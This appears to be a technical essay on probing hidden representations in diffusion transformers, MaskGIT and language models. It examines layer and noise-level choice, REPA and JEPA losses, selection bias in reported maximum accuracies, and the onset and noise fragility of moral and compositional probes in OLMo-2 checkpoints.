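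The two optimal settings are rough and may not apply to other models. The paper lists noise levels of 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, so the true peaks could be well away from 30% and 60%. These percentages are shares of the model's noise steps, so 60% in Veo3 need not mean the same mixture as α = 0.6. King and colleagues compared Veo3 with Wan 2.2, an openly available video generator, by checking whether the videos each model placed close together were the ones whose captions a language model placed close together. Agreement peaked at 60% noise in both models. Wan 2.2 peaked at about 25% depth, whereas Veo3 had one peak early in the network and another late.

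The maximum score over a grid of layers and noise levels understates how much information is available across the whole grid, even if selection bias inflates that score slightly. In a smaller experiment with 100 training clips per action, a linear classifier on the single best combination of layer and noise level reached 17.0%. A weighted sum of features from 12 layers and four noise levels raised this to 21.9%, and combining the features by attention raised it to 24.9%.

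Choosing the noise level first and then the layer would save effort, but whether this works seems to depend on the model. In Alpamayo, Zhang and colleagues fitted one probe for each layer and denoising step. Deep layers consistently did better than shallow ones, but the best layer changed from step to step. To avoid depending on one layer, they joined the averages from all 36 layers into a single vector. In image models, *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the noise level changed the height of the accuracy curve across layers but hardly changed its shape.

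### Why accuracy falls in the late layers

The curve that Meng and colleagues studied rises with depth, peaks and then falls. They propose that it falls because the late layers write the prediction target into the residual stream, which makes information about the image's content harder to read but doesn't remove it. The common explanation is that the layers represent finer and finer detail, and that the curve peaks where the level of detail suits the task. Meng and colleagues point out that this made sense for U-Nets, an older design whose layers work at different resolutions, but that there is little evidence for it in transformers, whose layers all have the same resolution.

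Their main test involves no training. It takes a marked point in one photograph, such as a cat's ear, and searches another photograph for the location whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to those at the marked point. They use a low noise level, reported as a log signal-to-noise ratio of 5.88, which corresponds to α of about 0.05 in the formula above.

A small example shows how extra information could spoil this kind of matching. Suppose the first two activations mark "ear" and "eye", and the third holds part of the prediction target:

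| Location | Activations |
|---|---|
| Ear, photo A | (1, 0, 3) |
| Ear, photo B | (1, 0, −3) |
| Eye, photo B | (0, 1, 3) |

The two ears have a cosine similarity of −0.8, while the ear in photo A and the eye in photo B have a similarity of 0.9, so the method matches the ear to the eye. If we delete the third activation, the similarities become 1 and 0, and the method correctly matches the two ears.

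Meng and colleagues tried three linear corrections: training a single convolutional layer on the activations, whitening the activations, and mapping them linearly onto those of the peak layer. The trained layer improved matching at every depth but helped most after the peak, and the other two corrections had a similar effect. At least part of the decline after the peak therefore comes from using untrained matching.

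This explanation doesn't account for why trained linear probes also become less accurate. In the example, a linear probe could give the third activation a weight of zero without losing accuracy. Yet the accuracy of Liang and colleagues' trained probes fell from 35.1% to 27.5% in the model that predicts clean pixels, and both of King and colleagues' probes performed much worse in the deepest layers of Veo3. In Meng and colleagues' own regressions, a linear function of the activations best predicted DINOv2's features for the same image at about the same depth where the matching peaked.

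Some of the content becomes harder to read linearly after the peak. The late layers may discard it, encode it nonlinearly, or write the target along overlapping directions. Meng and colleagues accept that their explanation can coexist with the older one.

They have better evidence that the prediction target affects the curve as a whole. They trained networks that differed only in what they predicted and found that accuracy started to rise later in networks that predicted a mixture of image and noise, such as the velocity, than in networks that predicted only the image or only the noise. The best layer to probe therefore depends on how the model was trained, so a layer chosen for one diffusion transformer may be a poor choice for another of the same size.

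### Does better probe accuracy mean better images?

REPA (representation alignment) made this question important. Sihyun Yu and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to speed up the training of diffusion transformers. During training, a small extra network uses the hidden states at one layer to predict the features that a pretrained encoder, such as DINOv2, computes from the clean image. The training loss decreases as the cosine similarity between the predictions and the encoder's features increases, patch by patch. After training, the encoder and the extra network are no longer needed.

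Yu and colleagues reported that aligning a diffusion model with an encoder that had higher linear-probe accuracy raised the model's own probe accuracy and lowered its FID. Many researchers concluded that the best encoder for REPA was the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 27 encoders in *What matters for Representation Alignment* and found a correlation of only 0.26 in absolute value between an encoder's linear-probe accuracy and the FID of the resulting generator. Accuracy accounted for about 7% of the variance in FID, and with 27 encoders a correlation this small could easily be chance.

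Four measures of spatial structure did much better, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.89. The simplest is the average cosine similarity between nearby patches minus the average between distant ones. It is high when the features divide the image into distinct regions. The encoder PE-Core-G had a probe accuracy of 82.8% and gave an FID of 32.3. PE-Spatial-B, a much smaller encoder derived from it and tuned for spatial tasks, had an accuracy of 53.1% but gave a better FID of about 21.

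Singh and colleagues also varied the probe accuracy of a single encoder, DINOv2, by adding a share of its summary token to every patch token. As they raised the share from zero to a half, probe accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. Adding the same vector to every patch helps a probe that averages the patches, but also makes the patches more alike. For example, two perpendicular unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, but if we add a third unit vector, perpendicular to both, to each of them, their similarity rises to 0.5. The experiment shows that higher probe accuracy can come with worse images. It can't show that class information is useless for generation, because it also reduced the contrast between patches.

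These FIDs were measured early in training. In one comparison of four encoders, including PE-Core-G, standard REPA gave FIDs between 1.98 and 2.44 after four times as many steps and with classifier-free guidance. The choice of encoder seems to affect mainly how fast the generator learns.

Singh and colleagues' correlations use the accuracy of the target encoder. The evidence is mixed on whether probe accuracy on a diffusion model's own hidden states tracks image quality. In Liang and colleagues' results, the pixel model with unreadable hidden states also produced very poor images. But of the two DINOv2 models, the one that predicted velocity had slightly higher probe accuracy and an FID three times as high (lower is better). Liang and colleagues also probed the networks without a label, but computed FID on images generated with a label and guidance.

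Meng and colleagues compared six models with different targets and training weights. The accuracy curve had collapsed to a low peak in both the model with the best FID (60.6) and the model with the worst (82.7). Six models are too few to estimate a correlation, but a low peak didn't rule out relatively good images.

Probe curves may still be useful for deciding where to apply REPA. Meng and colleagues predicted that the best layer would be the last one before content information starts to build up, and that it would move earlier during training. Moving the alignment from layer 13 to layer 9 in stages gave an FID of 11.4, compared with 12.3 for both the reverse schedule and keeping it at layer 11 throughout. This agrees with their prediction, but the difference is small and they used only 10,000 generated images per model.

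### What remains untested for combined attributes

Most of these experiments probe a single category, usually the class of the main object. King and colleagues probe actions and scene geometry, Meng and colleagues match parts of objects, and Zhang and colleagues predict the quality of a driving path. None of the experiments measures joint accuracy for factors such as colour, shape and size, or tests a probe on combinations it wasn't trained on.

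King and colleagues' captioning experiment comes closest to testing for compositional attributes. They trained a language model to describe clips from Veo3's activations. A correct caption, such as "putting an apple into a fruit basket", must name the right objects in the right roles. The captions scored 290 on CIDEr, which measures the phrases they share with reference texts, while captions based on SigLIP scored 205. But CIDEr gives partial credit for a caption that names the right objects in the wrong roles, and the language model can guess likely combinations from its training.

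We therefore can't assume that the best layer and noise level for object class are also best for colour or shape, or that one setting suits both. Suppose a colour probe is 95% accurate at 75% noise and 90% at 25%, while a shape probe is 60% accurate at 75% noise and 92% at 25%. Reporting each factor's maximum gives 95% and 92%. Joint accuracy can't exceed 60% at 75% noise or 90% at 25% noise, and at 25% noise it could be as low as 82% if the two probes make their errors on different images. To find the maximum joint accuracy, researchers have to score all the factors on the same images at each layer and noise level.

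In scenes with several objects, averaging can lose which colour goes with which shape. An attention probe might recover these pairings, especially at low noise, where local detail survives. A fair test would use scenes that contain the same colours and shapes in different pairings, with the same null prompt for every scene.

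## The maximum-accuracy table for MaskGIT and what a maximum can show

Farid and colleagues list a "maximum linear probe accuracy" for each of seven versions of a video generator, from 26% to 56%, but don't state what they took the maximum over. It is therefore unclear how many scores they compared. Readers can usually count the scores when researchers report only the best one from a grid of layers and noise levels.

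The generator is MaskGIT, a transformer that produces images or videos as discrete tokens. A separate tokenizer splits the picture into patches and replaces each one with the number of a vector in a fixed list, called a codebook. MaskGIT is trained to predict hidden numbers from the visible ones. To generate, it starts with every number hidden and fills them in over several rounds, starting with the predictions it gives the highest probability. In Farid and colleagues' experiments, MaskGIT was much worse at unseen compositions than DiT, a diffusion transformer, and they attribute this to its discrete training target.

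### Predicting hidden states as well as tokens

MaskGIT's usual loss is the cross-entropy at the hidden positions, which depends only on the probability the model gives the correct codebook entry, so it doesn't reflect which entries resemble each other. For example, if the correct entry is a patch of bright red, the loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on a slightly darker red or on green.

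Farid and colleagues add a second loss based on JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), a method for training networks to predict their own internal representations. At each chosen layer, it works as follows:

1. Take the hidden states of all tokens and divide the positions into a context and a target, usually blocks of neighbouring patches.
2. Pass the context's hidden states through a small feed-forward network that predicts the target's hidden states.
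3. Compute the average squared difference between the predicted and actual states.

Suppose a target state is (0.8, −0.4). A prediction of (0.5, 0) has squared differences of 0.09 and 0.16, so the loss is 0.125. A closer prediction of (0.7, −0.3) has a loss of 0.01. Unlike cross-entropy on codebook numbers, this loss decreases as the prediction gets closer to the target.

The same network produces the context and target states, so it could reduce the loss to zero by making all its hidden states identical. To prevent this, training treats the targets as fixed numbers and adjusts only the predictor and the context states. Farid and colleagues write in their main text that the targets come from a slowly updated average of the model's weights, but in their appendix the transformer itself computes them.

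The total loss is

L = L_MaskGIT + λ · Σ L_JEPA(l)

where the sum runs over the chosen layers l, and λ sets the weight of the second loss. Unlike REPA, the JEPA loss needs no external pretrained encoder.

Farid and colleagues say they can only speculate about why continuous targets help. They hypothesize that a model trained on categorical decisions can lose the separate factors somewhere between input and output, even when it receives them explicitly.

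### The seven scores

The table covers CLEVRER-Kubric, a set of computer-rendered videos of cubes and spheres that are red or green and large or small. It lists scores from lowest to highest for the level-2 composition 111, which here is the large red cube.

| Layers with the JEPA loss | Maximum probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 | 26.35% |
| 6 | 27.61% |
| 7, 9 | 36.62% |
| 6, 8 | 38.16% |
| 7, 8, 9, 11 | 47.25% |
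| 6, 8, 10 | 53.52% |
| 7, 9, 11 | 56.27% |

The layer numbers in the table show where Farid and colleagues applied the loss while training the generator. The probes are output probes, which are applied to the finished videos, so the first row does not give the accuracy of a probe attached to layer 8. Each row describes a different generator, and the table therefore doesn't show which layer best encodes colour or shape.

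The scores also have no obvious chance level, because the usual 12.5% for three binary factors applies to a single object. These videos contain five to seven stationary objects and up to three moving ones, so a probe could detect "red" from one object and "cube" from another. Farid and colleagues mention a related failure in which MaskGIT trained without the JEPA loss produces the right colours but has trouble assigning them to specific shapes.

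"Maximum" most likely means the highest score over training checkpoints, since most of Farid and colleagues' figures plot probe accuracy during training. It could also mean the highest score over training seeds or over generation settings, such as the number of rounds. The researchers say they will release their code on publication, which should settle the question.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

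A measured accuracy is the true accuracy plus an error from the limited sample. The error is as likely to be positive as negative, but when we select the highest of several scores, we favour those with positive errors.

Suppose a generator has 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 50%, and we score each one on 256 new samples. The standard error of one score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 256) = 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. A single score is more than 5.1 points too high only 5% of the time. If the 20 errors are independent, the chance that none of the scores is that far too high is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the best score is at least 5.1 points too high in 64% of cases. On average, the largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected maximum is therefore 1.87 × 3.1 = 5.8 points too high, and we would report about 56% for a generator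 that never exceeds 50%.

The same calculation gives the average inflation, in percentage points, for other numbers of candidates and samples:

| Candidates | 100 samples each | 256 samples each | 1,024 samples each | 10,000 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 256 samples per candidate, even a search over ten layers, ten checkpoints and ten values of λ (1,000 candidates) would inflate the maximum by about 10 points, less than twice as much as a search over 20 candidates. Using larger samples reduces the inflation more reliably, since four times as many samples halve it.

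These figures assume that all candidates have the same true accuracy. If one checkpoint has a true accuracy of 70% and the other 19 are at 50%, the better one almost always scores highest, and its score is nearly unbiased. Selection bias is largest when the candidates are nearly tied.

### Correlated scores and real peaks

Scores often share part of their error. If a researcher tests 12 layers on the same images and those images happen to be difficult, all 12 scores will be low. The shared error shifts the scores together, so it doesn't affect which one is highest and adds no selection bias. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the example with 20 checkpoints, it falls from 5.8 points to 4.1 when ρ is 0.5, and to 1.8 when ρ is 0.9.

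Neighbouring checkpoints of a generator have similar weights, but their errors are not necessarily correlated. MaskGIT picks tokens partly at random. If we use the same random numbers at every checkpoint, similar weights will tend to produce similar videos with the same mistakes. If we draw new random numbers each time, the sampling errors are independent, however little the weights have changed. A probe's errors are usually highly correlated across epochs, because the same probe is tested on the same data after small changes to its weights. Choosing the best epoch therefore inflates the reported accuracy only slightly, unless the probe's decisions on the test data are still changing a lot.

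A peak in a training curve can also be real. Suppose five successive checkpoints score 35%, 48%, 55%, 46% and 38% on 256 samples each. The fall from 55% to 38% is almost four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be noise. The generator probably got better at the new composition and then lost much of the improvement. Its maximum would be a fair estimate of accuracy at the third checkpoint but too high for the finished model.

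We can distinguish a real peak from a lucky score by generating a new sample from the saved checkpoint. If all the checkpoints were truly at 50%, the top-scoring checkpoint's expected score on the new sample would be 50%, while a real peak at 55% would stay near 55%. Neighbouring checkpoints also provide some evidence, since a real rise often spans several of them, but shared errors can produce the same pattern.

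Even a confirmed peak has been shown for only one training run. With a different random seed, accuracy might peak elsewhere or not at all, and checking this requires retraining the generator.

### How large the differences in the table are

Farid and colleagues don't give the number of videos behind each score. They used 256 images per composition in a comparison on simpler shapes, but the scores in this table can't all come from a single set of 256 samples. Accuracy on 256 samples is always a multiple of 1/256, and six of the seven scores don't match one. For example, the multiples nearest 56.27% are 56.25% and 56.64%. The scores may be averages, or they may be based on a different number of videos or frames. If frames were scored individually, a large number of them would overstate the precision, because frames from the same video mostly succeed or fail together.

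The top two scores, 56.27% and 53.52%, differ by 2.75 points. If each score came from 256 independent samples, the standard error of a difference between two single scores would be about 4.4 points. Maxima vary less than single scores. The best of 20 equally good checkpoints would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a difference between two such maxima would have a standard error of 2.3 points. By either standard, the 2.75-point difference could easily be noise.

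The gap between 56.27% and 27.61% is nearly seven standard errors for single scores. If both are maxima over similar numbers of checkpoints, selection inflated both by similar amounts, and most of that inflation cancels in the difference. Even if selection had added 5.8 points to the higher score and nothing to the lower one, about 23 points would remain. Farid and colleagues write that they see "slight differences" between the combinations, but the best score in the table is about twice the worst.

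Differences between training runs could be larger than sampling error, and the table gives no results for repeated runs. Comparing the two generators that have the loss on the same number of layers gives a rough check. They differ by 1.3 points with the loss on one layer, 1.5 with two, and 2.8 with three. If the standard deviation between runs were 10 points, three differences this small would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Variation between runs is therefore probably not large enough to explain the rise from 27% with one layer to 55% with three.

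It is less clear why accuracy rises with the number of layers. The total loss adds up the layers' losses, so at λ = 0.6, the value Farid and colleagues chose, one layer has a weight of 0.6 and three layers have a combined weight of 1.8. If they used the same λ in every row, part of the improvement could come from a stronger JEPA loss overall. They could test this by dividing λ by the number of layers. The lower score with four layers suggests that adding layers doesn't always help, although layer 8 itself could be the cause, since it is the only difference between that generator and the best one. The four-layer generator's 9-point deficit is about two standard errors in the illustration, which is weak evidence after a search through seven rows.

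The table also has no row for MaskGIT without the JEPA loss, so it can't show how much the loss helps. Farid and colleagues show this by comparing training curves with and without the loss. On both CLEVRER-Kubric and their two-dimensional shapes, accuracy on unseen compositions was higher with the loss, but still lower than for models trained on continuous targets, such as DiT.

They also tested the JEPA loss on photographs of faces, without using a maximum. They generated 100 faces with an unseen combination of gender, hair colour and smile, and checked whether the most similar real photograph, according to DINOv2, had that combination. It did for 21% of the faces with MaskGIT alone and 31% with the JEPA loss. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which is not strong evidence by itself, but it is in the same direction as the curves.

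### Tuning on the composition that is reported

Farid and colleagues chose the layers by comparing scores on the large red cube, and they chose λ from a graph of probe accuracy. They describe both choices as tuning and mention no separate composition for tuning. The main comparison also emphasises level-2 accuracy, and the large red cube is the only level-2 composition. They therefore seem to have used the same composition to choose the settings and to show that the method works.

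If the seven settings were equally good, noise would inflate the highest score on 256 samples by about 4 points. A setting can also be truly better for large red cubes but no better for other new compositions. A larger sample of large red cubes would confirm that advantage without showing that it generalises.

Farid and colleagues could instead choose the layers and λ on the level-1 compositions, which MaskGIT hasn't seen either and which they already score. They could then score the large red cube once. A still better test would repeat the experiment with a different set of training compositions, so that another composition becomes the level-2 case.

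Researchers in domain generalisation have debated the same problem. They train classifiers on some kinds of image, such as photographs and sketches, and test them on another, such as cartoons. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among trained models. They compared rules that use only the training domains with an "oracle" that uses data from the test domain. They limited even the oracle's access to the test domain by scoring only the final checkpoint, and they recommended that researchers label oracle results as such. When they tuned every method with the same search budget, ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods.

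Selecting a checkpoint without the test domain also has a drawback, because it can miss a better model. Suppose checkpoint A is 95% accurate on familiar compositions and 30% accurate on a new one, while checkpoint B scores 94% and 55%. A rule that sees only familiar compositions picks A. The resulting 30% is a fair estimate of what that rule achieves, but training also produced a model that is much better on the new composition. The oracle finds that model and reports 55%, but only by using test data. Because oracle selection favors high scores, a low score under it is stronger evidence of failure, as in Uselis and colleagues' FSprites experiment, and a high score is weaker evidence of success.

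### Measured selection bias in language models

Three studies of hidden states in language models show how to measure or avoid this bias. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for facts about the letters in a word, such as its last letter. They used 800 examples per task and tested 12 layers of each model. They split the examples into three parts, with no word in more than one part. For each test part, they chose the layer by its accuracy on the other two, so a lucky score on the test part could not affect which layer they chose.

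The highest accuracy over layers was 0.1 to 1.9 points above the accuracy with held-out selection, depending on the task. The formula for independent errors gives a gap of about 2.9 points for 12 equally good layers, 800 examples and an accuracy near 50%. The measured gaps are smaller, as expected when the layers share test words and some are really better than others. The gap also didn't grow with model depth. Acharya and colleagues probed 12 layers in every model, so deeper models had no extra chances to score high by chance.

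A bias of up to 1.9 points is unimportant for many of their results, which are tens of points above a baseline that uses only simple properties of the word. It matters more for small effects. For example, at the last token of a word, probes predicted the word's length only 0.3 points better than this baseline, and an inflation of one or two points could have made that difference look like a finding.

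Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used a stricter procedure called nested cross-validation. They probed 11 language models for whether an answer to a question was correct, and had to choose a layer and the number of dimensions to keep. In an outer loop, they set aside one fifth of the data for testing. In an inner loop, they split the remaining four fifths again and used only those to choose the layer and the number of dimensions. They then scored that combination on the fifth they had set aside, and repeated the process with each of the other fifths as the test set.

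Cho and colleagues call the bias negligible and report +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large. These are differences in AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The first is close to zero, but the second is larger in magnitude than the standard deviation of 0.02 they give for GPT-2-Large's score, so it would matter when comparing similar scores. Selection shifts scores in only one direction on average, so the opposite signs suggest that the differences also contain noise from how the data were split.

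In both studies, the data for choosing a layer and the data for testing it contained different words or questions but shared a task and a source. We therefore can't infer from the small biases how well a layer chosen on familiar compositions would do on unseen ones. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on one question dataset and tested them on another, AUC was between 0.39 and 0.66, compared with 0.80 to 0.97 on their main dataset (chance is 0.5). That drop is far larger than any bias measured with nested cross-validation, though layer choice isn't its only cause, since the whole probe has to transfer. Training on several datasets together raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

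The best layer can also change with the experimental conditions. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a language model's activations at one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which one. For their main comparison across training checkpoints, they always read layer 24. In a supporting test with a weaker alteration and an untrained network, they chose the layer on two random seeds and scored it on the third. They selected layer 60 in all three rounds.

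Rubin and colleagues kept one layer fixed in their main comparison, which prevents a common error. If researchers pick a new best layer at every checkpoint, a rise in the curve can come from the change of layer as well as from a change in the model. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the fixed setting after seeing the results of a wider search. The choice of layer greatly affected the model's own answers. When asked which sentence had changed, the trained model was right 89.6% of the time if the alteration was made at layer 0, but only 37.7% if it was made at layer 6.

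They also point out that rotating the seeds can make the error bars around the average test score too narrow. No score is used to select its own setting, but each seed is used once for testing and twice for selection, so the three test scores are not independent.

### Reporting a maximum

A maximum confirmed on a new sample is good evidence that some checkpoint, layer or setting reaches that accuracy. For a hidden-state probe, this may be all a researcher wants to know. If the best layer decodes colour well, the information is available somewhere in the network, even if other layers do worse. A low maximum can also be informative. If 26.35% was the highest score at any checkpoint of the generator with the loss on layer 8, the finished model was very probably no better at producing large red cubes.

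A generator can reach a high maximum accuracy during training and still be poor at the end. One generator could climb to 56% and stay there while another reaches 56% briefly and ends at 20%, and both would have the same entry in a table of maxima. The full training curves would show the difference, and a table could report the final checkpoint next to the best one. If researchers want to use the best checkpoint in practice, they need a way to find it without the test composition.

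Maxima are a poor basis for ranking methods with similar scores, because a method can get a higher maximum just by having more attempts. Suppose two generators both have a true accuracy of 50%, and we score one at 10 checkpoints and the other at 40, using 256 samples per checkpoint. The expected maxima are 54.8% and 56.8%. A comparison between ordinary MaskGIT and a version with a tuned JEPA loss has a similar imbalance, since only the second involves choosing layers and a loss weight. To correct this, researchers could give ordinary MaskGIT the same number of training runs, with different learning rates or seeds, and select its best run by the same rule.

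Retesting a generator's best-scoring checkpoint takes little extra sampling. Scoring 20 checkpoints on 256 videos each takes 5,120 videos, and 256 new videos from the best one add only 5%. The new score is an unbiased estimate of that checkpoint's accuracy, as judged by the output probes. A hidden-state probe needs labelled inputs, which may be scarce, so researchers often have to use held-out selection or nested cross-validation to get more out of the same data.

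To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.75 points at the 5% significance level, we would need about 5,000 independent videos from each generator. That would still compare only two particular training runs. If the standard deviation between runs were 5 points, averaging three runs per method would leave a standard error of about 4 points in the difference, no matter how many videos each run produced, so more training runs would help more than more videos.

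## Language-model checkpoints: when probe accuracy stops rising

In language models, probe accuracy often reaches its ceiling early in training and stays there, so most checkpoints are practically tied for the maximum. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracks this in 37 published checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer language model, taken every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. By the last of these, the model had read about 76 billion tokens, 3.5% of the 2.2 trillion it would read in total.

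### Sentence pairs and the word-count baseline

The probes classify minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible apart from the property being tested. The standard moral dataset has 240 pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A probe can tell these apart by recognising a single loaded word. The compositional moral dataset has 200 pairs that keep the main action the same and change one or two milder words. In one pair, someone lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, someone gives the last loaf of bread to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. Other pairs change the consequence of the action or a person's role in it. Two further datasets of 210 pairs test sentiment ("excellent food" or "terrible food") and grammar (mostly scrambled word order).

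At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson averages the hidden states over the tokens of a sentence and fits one probe per layer. He summarises the 16 accuracies with an onset layer (the first layer where accuracy reaches 0.6), a peak layer (where accuracy is highest) and a breadth (the share of layers where accuracy reaches 0.6). If the accuracies for six layers were 0.55, 0.62, 0.80, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.58, the onset layer would be the second, the peak layer the fourth, and the breadth 4/6, or 0.67.

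The onset layer, breadth and peak layer stop being informative once accuracy saturates. When every layer passes 0.6, the onset layer is always the first and the breadth is always 1. In the larger OLMo-3 7B, many layers score close to 100%, and the peak layer depends on the probe's random seed. The 0.6 threshold is also low, because probes on the untrained 1B model already average 0.59 on the standard moral pairs.

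To date an attribute, Reblitz-Richardson uses the onset step, the first checkpoint at which accuracy averaged over all layers reaches 0.70.

| Dataset | Onset step | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Word-count baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.790 | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| Compositional moral | 5,000 | 0.709 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
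| Grammar | 6,000 | 0.717 | 0.774 | 0.59 |

The word-count baseline is a classifier that uses only the words in a sentence, not their order, and gives rare words more weight. The two sentences of a pair are always both in the training set or both in the test set. If they were split, the classifier would learn one sentence's label and then be tested on nearly the same words with the opposite label.

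Reblitz-Richardson requires the compositional probe to beat this baseline by at least 10 points. The probe leads by only 8 points at its onset and by 14 at step 36,000. The standard moral probe is 10 points behind its baseline at onset, so counting words would have worked better at that checkpoint than reading the model's hidden states. An onset step therefore doesn't mark when the model starts to add information beyond the words in its input.

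### How firm is the 4,000-step gap?

The compositional probe's onset comes 4,000 steps after the standard probe's. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a gradient, in which the model first learns moral vocabulary and later how to combine words into a moral judgement. He notes that the main difficulty with this interpretation is that the four onsets come in exactly the order of the word-count baselines, from highest to lowest, so the timing could reflect how easy each dataset is.

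The gap also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the standard probe would cross by step 4,000 and the compositional probe's average would never cross. We could instead date each attribute's onset to when accuracy is halfway between its untrained and final values. For the standard probe, halfway is about 0.775, which it had not reached at step 1,000. If the compositional probe's untrained accuracy is below 0.63, its halfway value is below 0.70, so its onset would be at step 5,000 or earlier and the gap would be at most 3,000 steps.

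Checkpoint spacing limits the precision further. An onset at step 1,000 means accuracy crossed the threshold between steps 0 and 1,000, so the true gap is anywhere from 3,000 to 5,000 steps. With a checkpoint only every 5,000 steps, both onsets would be recorded at step 5,000 and the measured gap would be zero.

Sampling error matters too, because the compositional test set has only 80 sentences. At an accuracy of 0.70, one layer's score has a standard error of about 5 points, and averaging over layers helps little if they all fail on the same sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the experiment with four random splits of the data, the onsets were at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. He used only one split for each of the other datasets. He also trained separate probes for six kinds of moral content, each tested on 16 sentences. The probe for violations of authority reached 100%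 accuracy at step 1,000 and the one for violations of loyalty at step 3,000, but tests this small can easily produce an apparent order. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the only reliable result is that all six were stable by step 3,000.

### Transfer to new kinds of sentence

A better test of whether the model combines words is to train the probe on three of the four kinds of compositional pair and test it on the fourth. The fourth kind is new to the probe, although the model may have read similar sentences. In the fully trained model, the probe averages 0.848 on this test, while the word-count classifier scores 0.598. The probe's accuracy on the unseen kind rises from 0.55 in the untrained model to 0.667 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, then levels off near 0.82 by about step 9,000. It passes 0.70 by step 3,000, before the attribute's official onset.

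Reblitz-Richardson takes these results as proof that the model reads moral value from context. The results rule out a probe that only memorises particular words, but word counts are a weak baseline because they treat all words as unrelated. A language model gives related words similar vectors, so a probe that measures how pleasant a sentence's words are could transfer from "protect" and "humiliate" to "safe" and "hurt" without combining anything. Pairs such as "innocent" and "guilty" or "welcome" and "unwelcome" fit this shortcut well, though some work against it, such as "hungry" and "wealthy", where the less pleasant word marks the moral sentence.

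Running the same transfer test on averaged word vectors that ignore context would show how accurate the shortcut is by itself. A stricter dataset would use every word equally often under both labels. For example, protecting a victim and exposing a fraudster are moral, while exposing a victim and protecting a fraudster are not. Adding up scores for single words cannot classify all four correctly, so a linear probe could succeed only if the model had already combined the words.

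### How the distance can change while accuracy doesn't

Accuracy measures only how many samples fall on the correct side of the probe's boundary. A sample's margin is its distance from that boundary, (w·h + b)/‖w‖, counted as positive on the correct side. Margins can keep changing after accuracy has reached its maximum.

Suppose the two classes lie on opposite sides of the boundary, each at an average distance m from it, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 perpendicular to the boundary. Accuracy is then Φ(m/0.2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If we add random noise of standard deviation σ to every activation, only the noise in that perpendicular direction can move a sample across the boundary, so accuracy becomes Φ(m/√(0.04 + σ²)).

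| Checkpoint | Distance m | Accuracy without noise | With σ = 1 | With σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 99.9% | 72% | 58% |
| Second | 2.0 | 100% | 98% | 75% |
| Third | 0.7 | 100% | 75% | 59% |

The distance between the classes more than triples from the first checkpoint to the second, and then most of that separation disappears. On 1,000 test samples without noise, we would expect one or two errors at the first checkpoint and almost none afterwards, so the accuracy curve would look flat. Its maximum would be 100%, and we could not tell from it that the separation had grown and then shrunk.

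### Fragility

Reblitz-Richardson's fragility test uses the noisy columns of such a table. For each layer, he trains a probe on clean activations and then tests it with noise of σ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. The critical noise is the smallest of these values at which accuracy falls below 0.6, or 10 if it never does. The three checkpoints in the example would have critical noise of 3, 10 and 3. A representation with low critical noise is called fragile.

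The next table gives the critical noise at different depths for the standard moral pairs. The last two columns are averages over all 16 layers.

| Step | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Average critical noise | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.590 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 7.81 | 0.728 |
| 4,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.941 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 7.90 | 0.943 |
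| 20,000 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.40 | 0.950 |
| 36,000 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.12 | 0.954 |

From step 4,000 to step 36,000, accuracy changes by little more than one point, while critical noise in the early layers falls from 10 to 1.8. (Accuracy at step 1,000 is 0.728 here but 0.760 in the onset table, perhaps because the probes started from different random weights.) The compositional probe also becomes more fragile. Its critical noise, averaged over the four splits, falls from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, a drop of more than twice the largest standard deviation between splits. That probe has less accuracy to lose before it reaches 0.6, which may explain some of the difference between the two datasets.

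For a linear probe, fragility is a coarse measure of how far samples lie from the decision boundary. A correctly classified sample at distance d stays on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ), which falls to 0.6 when σ is about four times d. If every sample lay at the same distance, any distance above about 0.76 would get the top score of 10, so fragility has a ceiling, as accuracy does. The late layers score 10 at every trained checkpoint in the table, so their fragility scores can't be used to tell whether they changed.

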